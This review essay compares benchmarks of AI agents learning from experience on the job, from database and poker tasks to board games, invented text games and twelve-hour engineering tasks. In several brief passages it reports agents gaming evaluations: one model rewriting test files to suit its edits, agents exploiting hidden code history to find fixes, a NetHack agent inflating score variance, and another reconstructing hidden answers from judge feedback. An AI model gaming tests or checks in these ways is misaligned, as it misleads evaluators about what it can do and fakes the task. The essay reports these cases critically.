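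The results for database facts, radio channels and survival estimates fit the prediction from the saxophone example, that notes help with lessons that fit in a sentence but hardly with judgement. Poker fits less well, because a lesson like "this opponent never folds" also fits in a sentence. An expert strategy that knew how each opponent played would have won about 1,140 big blinds over the 120 hands, while the best agent won 343. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 317 in the stateless run and only 115 in the stateful run. Two other stateless runs with Sonnet, under different memory software, came to 285 and 317, so luck in the stateless run probably doesn't explain the gap. A correct note is apparently not enough if the agent can't turn it into the right bet. Some notes may also have been wrong, since a few hands are weak evidence about an opponent and an agent that writes down a rule after each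 loss will record a lot of noise.

These results don't cover the newest models. In late November 2026, the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain still listed only the same twelve systems, with no score for Claude Fable or any GPT-6 model, although the site lists such models on other benchmarks. Some scores had changed. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history and Claude Code were tied at 24.1%, ACE had 7.7%, and Mem0, at 22.4%, had moved ahead of GPT-5.4 with its full history, at 18.9%. That further weakens the case for plain context over memory systems. Guessing Fable's score would be risky because the scores show no trend across models. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, though it is newer and costs more to run. Snorkel AI, which hosts the leaderboard, is also working on human scores for some of the sequences, which would show how much a person learns from the same tasks.

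### A trainee's second day

Trainee-Bench, which Fu, Mei and colleagues introduced in *The Agent's First Day* (2026), puts an agent in the role of a company intern. It gets two to six tasks at once, with different deadlines. It might have to audit transactions and plan an advertising campaign, then stop for a meeting, where it may receive another assignment. The instructions leave out some of what it needs, such as a password or a manual, so it has to search the files or ask simulated colleagues. A program generates the names, files and numbers from 181 templates, so remembering an old answer doesn't help.

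The main test has 50 of these scenarios and measures how well an agent copes, not whether it improves. The best model, GLM-5, completed 45% of the tasks. To study learning, Fu and colleagues made another 50 scenarios, each lasting two days. The second day has the same kinds of task in the same order, but with new details. After the first day, the agent finds out which checkpoints (steps that a program can verify) it missed and writes lessons for itself using MUSE, a memory framework designed for learning from experience. The scores are the average share of checkpoints passed.

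| Model | Tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 |

Both models did worse on the second day. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the agent drawing its lessons from the checkpoints it missed. It misses few on easy tasks, so it has little to write down, and on the second day it often fails at a different point, where the old lesson is irrelevant or misleading. Hard tasks produce more failures and so more lessons, and scores on them rose slightly.

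That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Fu and colleagues compare two different days and did not run the second day without the lessons, so they can't rule out that the new details made the easy tasks harder. They give no margins of error, and changes of 0.03 or 0.04 could easily be chance. DeepSeek's overall score on the second day is higher than its scores on both the easy and the hard tasks, which is impossible for an ordinary average, so either the weighting differs or one of the numbers is wrong. The models are also old (GPT-4o came out in 2024), and Fu and colleagues chose the pair for their middling performance. The result shows that a memory framework can make a weak agent worse after one day, but we can infer very little from it about current agents.

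In a further experiment on a subset of hard tasks, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o increasingly detailed hints about strategy, and its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. Several rounds of learning from its own experience added only 0.04. So GPT-4o could do most of this work when told how to approach it, but it couldn't work out that approach from its own failures. Patel had much the same complaint about his podcast tools. However, the hints came from people who knew the solutions, and a human trainee's score would also have risen sharply.

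### Ladders of professional assignments

The largest of these tests, *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October 2026. More than fifty professionals wrote assignments for it based on their own work. The exam has 120 ladders, each with five levels from one job, and covers 89 roles in fields from finance to healthcare.

In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip contains an old version of an open-source processor design. At the first level, it lists what has changed in the newest version and which bug fixes affect the chip. At the second, it uses its list of fixes to determine whether the team can trust a counter in the processor. It then adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares the patched design for a security review, and writes a notice for customers about the bugs in chips already on sale. The assignments differ, as they would in a real job,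 but each depends on earlier work.

An agent must pass each level of a ladder to reach the next, and every level it doesn't reach counts as a failure. To pass, a submission must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. Zhao and colleagues ran 17 combinations of models and harnesses through all the ladders in one fixed order. The models' weights were frozen, but the harness could carry notes and skills from one ladder to the next. In the first trial, agents had one attempt at each level. In the second, an agent that failed a level was told which category of the checklist it had failed in and could revise its work once.

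The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second. In the second trial, it finished 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). Across all 17 systems, feedback and a revision added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

Opus 5's score of 47.7% can't be read as a measure of how well it learns on the job, because there was no run without carried-over state and completion depends on both learning and ability. A system that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing any level it reached would pass about 46% of all levels and finish about 24% of the ladders, nearly the same as the best system in the exam. Opus 5's pass rate wasn't constant. It passed 86% of first levels, and its pass rates on the later levels it reached were 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. These rates didn't rise steadily, though a steady rise wouldn't have proved learning either.

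Zhao and colleagues do find that pass rates rise from level to level when they take the median over all systems. In the second trial, agents that had passed the first level passed the second 55% of the time, and agents that had passed the fourth passed the fifth 80% of the time. But the weaker attempts have dropped out by the later levels, which can raise the pass rate without any learning. Suppose an agent learns nothing, and has a 90% chance at every level of half the ladders and a 30% chance at every level of the rest. It passes 60% of first levels, 75% of the second levels it reaches and 84% of the third, because most of the ladders it is still climbing are those where it has a 90% chance. The checklists also grow from about 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth, so an agent that did learn might still have a falling pass rate. The researchers recognise that they can't use the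 rise to separate these effects.

They also describe a way to measure what the agent retains by repeating the exam with the harness reset to its starting state before each ladder. That would show the value of experience from other ladders, but not from the same ladder. The exam already has most of what a tester would need to answer the second question. An agent can start partway up a ladder with files that the researchers have prepared, so a tester could give those files to both a newcomer at level four and an agent that had worked its way up from level one, then compare the results.

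The gain from feedback doesn't fill this gap. Revising a report after a reviewer says the calculations are wrong is useful, but learning would mean getting the calculations right in the next report without the reviewer. The second trial allows a revision at every level, so an agent can get further just because it has a second chance at each one. With Sonnet 5, the share of ladders passed rose by 9.2 points at the first level and 12.5 points at the fifth. A similar pattern could appear without growing expertise. If an agent had the same chance of passing every level, and that chance went up from 65% to 74%, it would gain 9 points at the first level and about 11 at the fifth. To isolate learning, a tester could give feedback on levels one to four, then score only the first submission at level five and compare it with that of an agent that had the same files but no feedback.

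The harness made a large difference. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of levels on average in the second trial and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. General differences in how well the two harnesses handle files and tools are at least as likely to explain this gap as better memory is, because the gap was already there at the first level, where Hermes-Agent passed 57% and OpenClaw 40% in the first trial. At that point the agent hadn't learned anything from the current ladder, although it might have learned from earlier ones.

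The grading also adds some uncertainty. A separate agent marks the submissions and agrees with human markers on 96.9% of checklist items, but a single wrong mark can fail a good submission. If the disagreements were random, the agent would match human markers on all 27 items only about 42% of the time. The effect on the final verdicts is much smaller because most bad submissions would fail anyway, but good submissions may fail more often than one would expect from the 96.9% agreement.

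### Ordinary work in one long session

When Froger and colleagues kept one session open across ordinary tasks, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had steady average success rates but became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average success on bug reports fell by only 0.2 percentage points, but the share of bugs it fixed in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. This measure of consistency fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. An agent that does a task correctly only on some days may be harder for an employer to use than one would expect from its average success rate.

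Agents sometimes carried mistakes over from one task to later ones. In one sequence, an agent working with a simulated smartphone wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It reused the script in later tasks without checking whether there were more than 130 contacts, and nothing warned it if there were. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time when their scripts had a fixed limit and 86.7% of the time when their scripts checked that they had fetched everything. Agents may have written the scripts with fixed limits in harder situations, so the limit may not explain all of the 9.5-point difference.

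DeepSeek v4 Pro, the model that lost accuracy in long sessions, rewrote existing test files 542 times in the bug sequences and 56 times when it started each bug afresh. It tended to make broad edits early and then change the tests to suit them. This decline in its working habits would be hard to see in an evaluation that recorded only how quickly the agent finished.

The clearest case of learning came from a mistake in a pilot run. Froger and colleagues had set up the software containers incorrectly, and the agents discovered that they could look up the correct fixes in the hidden history of the code. By the third task, their success rate was 100%. Agents that started afresh on each bug never found this exploit. So agents can transfer a discovery quickly when it is simple and applies to every later task, but whether the discovery is good depends on the workplace.

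The researchers also tried training a model to work in long sessions. They used Muse Glimmer-30B, a fairly small model from Meta, which solved 45.8% of the bugs when it started each one afresh but only 25.6% in a continuous session. Ordinary reinforcement learning on separate assistant tasks left this gap at about 22 points. They then trained the model on the same tasks, but began each example with an earlier session of about 100,000 tokens, including its mistakes, which the model continued with six more tasks. The reward for each task gave 85% of the weight to its own result and the rest to the average result of the tasks after it. Afterwards, the model solved 42.0% of the bugs in a continuous session and 48.0% when it started each one afresh, although the training had contained no software engineering.

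This is relevant to the suggestion, made in reply to Patel, that practice environments might themselves teach models to learn on the job. Here, practice on one kind of work did produce a general skill of coping with accumulated experience. Most of the improvement came from exposure to long histories, since a version that practised one task at a time after such a history reached 41.3%. But the trained model still did worse with experience than without it, so on these tasks it had learned to limit the harm from past experience but not to benefit from it. A more positive sign came from MemoryArena, a benchmark where later tasks do depend on earlier ones. The training raised the model's success rate on formal physics problems there from 35% to 55%, while ordinary training lowered it to 25%.

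### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between these tests comes from the scoring. Continual Learning Bench gives a fixed bug a higher score the fewer of its 40 allowed steps the agent uses. An agent that fixes a bug in 20 steps without experience and in 12 with it goes from 0.525 to 0.725. Froger and colleagues count only whether the agent fixed the bug, so the same improvement wouldn't change their success rates. It would appear in their effort figures, where they did find a large change. On software, the two studies probably found the same effect: experience makes agents faster at a familiar codebase, which would save money for an employer who pays by the hour, but does little for the number of bugs they can fix.

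The results on long histories also seem to conflict. Keeping everything in context worked best in Continual Learning Bench. But when Froger and colleagues enlarged the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens, so that agents could keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, every model got worse at fixing bugs. Opus 4.6's success rate ended up 7.1 points below its rate in fresh sessions, and DeepSeek's 15.1 points below. The results may differ because nearly everything an agent sees in the Amazon database is relevant to later questions about it, whereas most of the text from thirty old bugs has nothing to do with the next one. Summarising early doesn't solve the problem, because agents then spend effort rediscovering what the summary left out. So for Lambert to be right that more context and better retrieval will be enough, retrieval would have to improve a good deal, at least for these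 models. Newer models may cope better. In a test of repeated practice, the research group Epoch AI found that only Claude Fable models benefited significantly from keeping more than 250,000 tokens before summarising.

Feedback explains some of the unevenness, but less neatly than one would expect if Greenblatt is right that agents learn best when someone else marks their work. The poor results on the unmarked survival estimates fit his view. But poker gives a result after every hand, and gains there were just as poor, perhaps because luck decides so many hands. In Trainee-Bench, the feedback was specific and correct but described a failure that might not happen again. Feedback seems to help when it points to something that will still be true in the next task, as facts about a database usually will be.

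In both Continual Learning Bench and the work of Froger and colleagues, some agents did worse because of what they remembered, and this may have happened in Trainee-Bench too. The Continual Learning Exam couldn't have detected this, since an agent held back by its notes would just have a lower completion rate. People can also learn the wrong lesson, but it would be unusual for a new employee to get worse at poker, or at easy office tasks, with practice.

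The tests are less helpful on whether agents stop improving early, as Patel's view implies they do. In the furniture sequence, the curve flattens after three tasks, but the later scores are often above 0.9 out of 1, so there was little left to gain. The other sequences are short, with at most 120 tasks, and most changes of conditions come after only a few dozen. No one compared agents that update their weights between tasks with agents that only keep notes. Continual Learning Bench accepts agents that update their weights, but all twelve entries keep their experience in text or files. Froger and colleagues changed the model's weights through training, but they did so before the test began, and the training taught the model nothing about the particular workplace.

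## Repeated practice at one unfamiliar task

The simplest way to look for learning is to have an agent repeat an unfamiliar task many times and plot its scores. Because the task stays the same, a change in scores can't be due to later assignments being easier or harder. In July 2026, two tests of this kind had opposite results for the same models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made no progress over repeated playthroughs of an obscure board game, but their average scores rose for 12 hours on a set of 134 other tasks. A third test, from October, found improvement in newer models and examined what they had learned.

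### A board game with no improvement

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which agents repeatedly play the first five days of the campaign in Earthborne Rangers, a game where players explore a wilderness and pursue objectives by playing cards. The game suits a test of learning because models are unlikely to have memorised it and it needs little spatial reasoning, which many models are bad at. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours. The agents played either 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook, a card database and a map. They were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, which left 24 for experimenting in the longer version, and were encouraged to take notes.

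The scores of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat, far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an expert player achieved. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

The agents kept chasing objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were causing them "fatigue". Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and lasts about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and lasts about five. Because of their mistake, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both took 2.1 and lasted fewer than eight. They had many chances to notice it, since 30 playthroughs contain 150 days.

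The agents also experimented very little, even though the best deck may let them achieve twice as many objectives as the worst. Epoch AI counts 32 broad types of deck, but each agent used one type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried another. Opus 4.8 tried only about a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1.

The researchers gave the agents a strategy guide written with an experienced player's knowledge, to test whether they struggled to discover good advice or to follow it. The guide raised their results by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggested that they couldn't play well even with good advice. But Epoch AI later added a correction saying that a more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, had a larger effect. The correction doesn't give the size of that effect, but it weakens the claim that the agents couldn't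 use good advice and makes their failure to discover it themselves look more important.

The original human comparison was also based on only one experienced player's recollections and a recent near-perfect playthrough. The researchers guessed that newcomers would achieve between zero and eight objectives on their first attempt, so the agents may have started ahead of many beginners. They also acknowledged that a different set-up might improve the agents' play. A few informal trials with code execution, Claude Code and Codex had made no significant difference, but the researchers hadn't yet tried teams of agents or transcripts of expert games.

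### Newer models do improve

Within a few months, the flat result no longer held for the best models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's regularly updated page, now measures learning by comparing the best of the last two scores in a ten-playthrough run with the best score in a two-playthrough run, where the agent must do as well as it can immediately. The short run is roughly a stateless control, although its second playthrough can benefit from the first. At the time of an outside audit in July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Five is the highest figure from several models and settings, each with only a handful of runs, so luck may have contributed to it.

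Practice beyond ten playthroughs seemed to add little. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them in September because they were expensive and consistently produced null results. Those results would fit Patel's expectation that agents level off early, but the researchers stopped the long runs before reporting the larger gains, so Opus 5.5 might have kept improving with more practice.

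Newer models also score much higher overall. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's list of Benjamin Ou's reports. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card that lets a player bypass much of the game's travel and fatigue. Earlier models had used the card without realising its potential, while the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI has since banned it, to measure learning of the whole game rather than of "one weird trick". The ban makes sense for that purpose, but one would also hope that practice leads to discoveries like this. The score alone doesn't show whether Astra needed practice to make it.

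The human comparison has improved too. In July and August, Epoch AI paid 15 people with varying experience to play under similar conditions for up to 60 hours each, and 13 played long enough to be included. They earned a bonus for reaching ten objectives, which the researchers labelled "better than AI". Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average done better than the median participant and have occasionally matched the best one. Comparing how much people and agents learn is harder, because researchers can't reset a person's memory. Instead, they subtract people's scores on their first two playthroughs from their final scores. Participants knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, which may exaggerate their improvement, although the transcripts showed them making an earnest effort from the start.

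The audit, by the firm Generality Labs, criticised EBR-bench for making learning unnecessarily hard. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, so the auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping useful notes is part of the ability it wants to measure, though it accepts that a more helpful harness might produce more learning. Even changing how much text an agent could accumulate before summarising it shifted some models' scores by one to three objectives, as much as most of the newer models gained from practice.

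### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 invented text games. Unlike Earthborne Rangers, which comes with a rulebook, these games leave the player to discover the most important rules, some of which deliberately contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. The agent chooses among listed actions, sees what happens, and gets a score at the end. It plays most games five times in a row and the five hardest ten times, and the researchers repeat the whole process three times from scratch.

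Eleven models ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. In the table, 100 is the best possible score in a game or an estimate of it. Improvement is the average score over the last two or three episodes minus the average over the first two or three.

| Model | Best episode | Average episode | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
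| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

Every model improved. Li and colleagues say that Qwen 3.8 Max learned the most, but its lead of 1.4 points over Astra and 2.2 over Opus 5.5 is well within the variation between trials. The measure also understates the improvement of fast learners relative to slow ones. An agent that scores 20 on its first attempt and 60 on the next four has improved by 40 points, but this counts as only 20 because the starting score is the average of the first two attempts, which is 40.

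Changing only the harness made about as much difference as moving to a new generation of model. In Claude Code, Opus 5 averaged 62.3 and improved by 27.1, slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 41.1 in OpenCode to 54.8 in Codex. The table therefore ranks the models as they perform in OpenCode, which suits some of them better than others.

Li and colleagues also compared six ways of handling experience, including a stateless control. The table below gives their results for two models, with OpenCode added for comparison.

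| What carries over to the next episode | Opus 5: average | Opus 5: improvement | Kimi K3: average | Kimi K3: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6 | −5.1 | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Full record of past episodes | 48.2 | +11.4 | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Lessons from each episode (Reflexion) | 48.8 | +11.6 | 40.4 | +14.8 |
| Bank of reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 45.3 | +12.3 | 40.1 | +8.3 |
| Rewritten prompt and helper program (EvoTest) | 51.3 | +9.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 |
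| Workflows from successful episodes only (AWM) | 37.8 | +0.7 | 37.0 | +4.8 |
| OpenCode session and files | 53.8 | +21.3 | 50.2 | +17.1 |

Scores fell or hardly moved in the stateless control, so the improvement in the other conditions comes from experience. Among the methods with memory, the one that ignores failures did worst, which makes sense because a failed attempt in these games is often the best clue to a rule.

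Li and colleagues emphasise that the full record can beat more elaborate summaries. That is true for Kimi K3, but with Opus 5 the results of several methods are too close to tell apart. They do give a good example of how a summary can do harm. In a game about combining gems, an agent using EvoTest tried one advanced combination, which failed. After that, its prompt included a rule against ever attempting any combination of that kind, including ones that would have worked. An agent with the full record could at least see that the rule rested on a single failure.

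### Did the agents discover the rules?

An agent might raise its score by repeating whatever worked last time rather than by working out a rule. To guard against this, half of the games change the characters, menus or layouts between episodes but keep the same rules. In one game, the player serves dishes to a king with hidden tastes. GPT-5 Mini kept serving whichever dish came first on the menu, even though the king rejected some of these dishes. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes, found that sourness didn't matter, and tested temperature and saltiness. Opus 5 worked out a condition involving five features and repeatedly got full marks on new menus.

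In these changing games, Opus 5.5 improved by 19.9 points and Astra by 18.2. Opus 5 with nothing carried over got 6.3 points worse, which suggests that the later versions weren't easier. So some of what the newer models learned must have applied beyond the exact situation where they learned it. This is fairly good evidence that they discovered rules, though an agent could do well with a partial rule or a useful habit.

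Li and colleagues also looked for direct evidence in the agents' notes and actions, but their labels are of limited help. The labels show whether at least one run contained evidence for a rule, not how often agents found it. In many games the criteria also count successful play as evidence, and some of the evidence comes from episodes after the scored ones. The researchers sensibly don't combine the labels into an overall rate, and they assigned none to Opus 5.5 or Astra.

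A comparison with unchanging versions of the same games shows that a rule is harder to learn than a sequence of moves. Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the situation repeated exactly and by 2.2 when it changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points, respectively. In an office game where objects on a boss's desk reveal what the boss likes, Opus 5 read the clues and got the maximum score of 137. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

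An agent can know a rule and still fail to plan for it. In a game about assigning hotel guests to rooms, Opus 5 wrote down the relevant taboos correctly, then gave early guests the rooms that a later one needed. On the next attempt, it kept some rooms free.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar jump in understanding in another set of unfamiliar games, where players have to work out the mechanics. Once a frontier model understands the mechanics, it usually needs about as many actions as a person does. But the analysis compares actions only on levels that Astra completed, so it provides little evidence about how the model performs when it fails to understand.

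Li and colleagues had between 21 and 30 college students play each game. The top student's best episode in each game averaged 84.3 across the games, ahead of every agent. But the top student was chosen separately for each game, so there may be no single student who did that well overall. Across all eligible students, the best episode averaged 43.6 and improvement was 10.4 points. Ten of the eleven models beat both figures. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, because writing code helped agents in some games and the students couldn't do it.

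The researchers suggest that people learn better partly because they try more varied strategies. Students repeated their previous moves less often than agents did, and after a bad episode they set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. However, the 33% figure comes from only 39 bad episodes, and the 22% figure includes agents with no memory, which could hardly learn from a bad episode. The suggestion fits the small range of decks in EBR-bench. It also fits one run of the gem game in which Opus 5 treated its recipes as complete too early and finished with 426 points out of 791.

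### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of practice, in which agents spend at least 12 hours testing and revising their work on one large task. The 134 tasks include designing a processor, forecasting battery health, auditing insurance claims and proving theorems. An agent can run its own tests at any time and submit its work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or other feedback. The researchers, at the Chinese company ByteDance, record the best score so far on each task and average these scores over all the tasks.

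For each of five models, the average follows this curve closely:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, Smax is the ceiling the curve approaches, tmid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β determines how sharply it rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, Smax is 0.55, tmid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93. At 0.8 hours, the term in brackets is 1 + 1, so the score is 0.55 / 2 = 0.275. At 12 hours, (0.8/12)^0.93 is about 0.081, so the score is 0.55 / 1.081, or about 0.51.

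| Hours | Score from the formula | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.275 | – |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.498 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.513 |
| 24 | 0.53 | – |

Half of the eventual progress comes in the first 48 minutes, and going from 12 hours to 24 would add only about 0.02. Zhu and colleagues also fitted curves to just the first six and a half hours, and these predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within one point on a 100-point scale.

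They explain the shape with a model in which a task consists of many small achievements, and each one makes some of the others easier to reach. If x is the fraction achieved so far, progress is proportional to x(1 − x), because achievements already made help with the next ones and those still missing are the room for improvement. They also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of work, so that progress depends on the logarithm of time:

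dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

Solving this gives the curve above. The explanation is plausible for software, where a program that runs makes it easier to find the remaining bugs. But three other S-shaped curves fit the data nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39 for this one, so the fit doesn't establish the explanation.

### How a smooth average can mislead

Single runs improve less steadily than the average. The web page for ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) shows some agents' scores rising early and then stalling, and others staying flat until a late breakthrough. In one run, GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours trying to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions raised that score by at least a tenth of a point. The biggest jump came in the fifth hour, after feedback on the separate parts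 of the task showed that its estimates of the source's motion were the main weakness.

Uneven runs can average out to a smooth curve. Suppose the score on every task stays at zero until the agent has one decisive idea, then jumps to full marks. The average score at any moment is then the share of tasks on which the agent has had its idea. If these breakthroughs are suitably spread over time, that share can follow the formula exactly. In that case β would describe how widely the breakthroughs were spread, not how gradually any agent learned. So an employer can't use the average curve to predict how an agent will do on one particular project after six hours.

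Recording the best score so far causes a more serious problem, because that number can never fall. An agent that tried random solutions for 12 hours would also have a rising curve. During development, Zhu and colleagues saw an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack deliberately make its results more variable. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, while its average was 484. In a fluid dynamics task, another agent used the feedback from more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden answers and got a perfect score without solving the physics. The researchers changed or removed the affected tasks, but both examples show that an agent's score can improve with feedback without the agent learning in any useful sense.

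To separate the effect of experience from that of repeated tries, Opus 4.8 worked on each of 17 tasks for 12 hours in two ways. One agent worked continuously, while the other made six fresh attempts of two hours each, of which only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the fresh attempts 36.1. This 6.9-point gap can't be attributed to experience alone, because the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as what it had learned. If a program takes ten hours to write, an agent that has to start over every two hours will do badly, however good its memory. A fairer comparison would let the restarted agent keep either its files or its history, but not both.

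Even real learning during a task may not help an agent with later tasks. An agent that tries hundreds of settings for a delivery-route program and keeps the fastest has searched successfully. If it also works out why that setting is fast, and can then write a better program for next month's routes in one hour instead of twelve, it has learned something that carries over. EdgeBench can't distinguish these two cases because each run ends after one task, with no related second task on which to measure forward transfer.

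The same limitation applies to the claim that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. Zhu and colleagues measured how much different models improved in two hours on 18 tasks where their first attempts were about equally poor. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. A larger share of the newer models' submissions beat their previous best, so the gain doesn't come only from submitting more often. That is impressive progress in using feedback, but equal first attempts don't mean equal ability. A better programmer may write an equally bad first draft of an unfamiliar program and still fix it faster because of skills she already had.

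### Why some curves rise and others stay flat

Both July tests included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so a difference between models can't explain why the curves differ. Scoring is part of the explanation, because an agent's best score so far tends to rise with more attempts even if it learns nothing. For example, if its results in a board game vary around 6 objectives with a standard deviation of 2, its best result in 30 playthroughs will average about 10. A best-so-far curve for EBR-bench would probably have risen too.

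What carries over between attempts matters at least as much. In EdgeBench, the agent keeps its best program and builds each improvement on it, much as a person does when writing a report. In EBR-bench, each playthrough starts with a new game, and the agent has to play well again with only its notes and summaries to help, which is more like learning an instrument. Most jobs involve both. Longer context also helped in EdgeBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a million tokens of context than with 200,000. All of that history was about the task in hand, unlike in the long sessions that Froger and colleagues studied.

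The tests also differ in the feedback they give. In the gravitational-wave run, a judge scored each part of the task separately, which showed the agent where to look next. In Earthborne Rangers, an agent has to discover the objectives for itself, and a poor deck choice may not hurt it until hours of play later. Learn2Play Bench has much shorter episodes and always responds to the same action in the same way, so an agent can more easily connect a result with its cause. This fits Greenblatt's view that agents learn best when they don't have to judge their own work.

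Familiarity probably helps too, but the evidence is mixed. Many EdgeBench tasks involve programming, which models have been trained on heavily, and an agent that already knows how to debug can make good use of an error message. But models also improved on Learn2Play Bench, whose invented rules they had not been trained on, so unfamiliar rules alone can't have kept the board-game scores flat. It seems more likely that unfamiliarity hurts most when feedback is slow and the task is long, as in EBR-bench, but no one has varied these factors separately. The October test also used mostly newer models, which have started to improve at the board game too.

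### How far games stand in for jobs

Epoch AI argues that learning a game is a reasonable proxy for learning a job, because both involve figuring something out from scratch. Games also make good experiments because a tester can restart them, score them automatically and choose ones the model hasn't seen.

But a new employee rarely starts without relevant knowledge. An accountant who changes firms already knows accounting. She has to learn things like which clients pay late and who approves expenses, and she can ask her colleagues. A game whose rules contradict common sense is designed to remove the advantage of general knowledge, so an agent could learn such games slowly and still quickly pick up the few new facts that a job requires.

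Games are also easier than real work because their rules don't change partway through, the score is clear, and a bad decision has no effect after a restart. Workers can't repeat the same week ten times and have only the last two count. Patel's video editor would have to learn an audience's taste from view counts and a few remarks, when each video is different and many things besides the editing affect how it does. These games don't closely resemble that task. The professional tasks in EdgeBench are closer, because the feedback imitates a client's comments, but they still concern one piece of work over one long day.

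An agent whose game scores don't improve with practice may also struggle with long, unfamiliar work that comes with little guidance, but flat scores aren't evidence that it can't learn a firm's routines. Improving scores show that an agent can learn from experience under favourable conditions. None of the three studies tested whether the models that learn games fastest also learn workplace tasks fastest. An employer would need to know this before using game scores to choose an agent.

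## Adapting to unfamiliar internal tools

A company's own software is probably the closest thing in office work to a game with hidden rules. The booking system may count weekdays from Sunday, or the priority field may use a reversed scale, and few employees may know why. Training data doesn't contain these quirks, the documentation tends to be incomplete or wrong, and the next update may change them. So if an agent gets better at using such a system, it has very likely learned from using it.

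Popular products are a worse test of learning on the job than unfamiliar internal tools. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared agents with and without access to official documentation. On ServiceNow, a widely used platform for office workflows, the documentation lowered Claude Sonnet's success rate by 6.3%, because agents spent many of their actions reading instead of doing the task. The models may have had little to learn from the documentation because they already knew the platform from training.

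Researchers therefore make tools unfamiliar on purpose. The full test has four steps:

1. They take a set of working tools and hide or scramble whatever explains them, such as names, descriptions and the labels of the inputs.
2. The agent tries the tools and keeps what it learns.
3. It gets new tasks that need the same tools, and the researchers record how often it succeeds and how many calls (single uses of a tool) it makes.
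4. They change something without telling the agent and repeat the third step.

For comparison, an agent that has the true documentation can do the same tasks. Its score is a rough estimate of how well an agent could do if it had learned everything about the tools. Continual Learning Bench doesn't provide this estimate.

### Learning without a manual

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a tool can be opaque. A tool has documentation opacity if it behaves predictably and someone could describe it, but nobody has described it correctly, as with old company systems that depend on what the staff happen to know. It has intrinsic opacity if even its maker can't describe it fully, as with a search engine whose ranking nobody can predict in every case.

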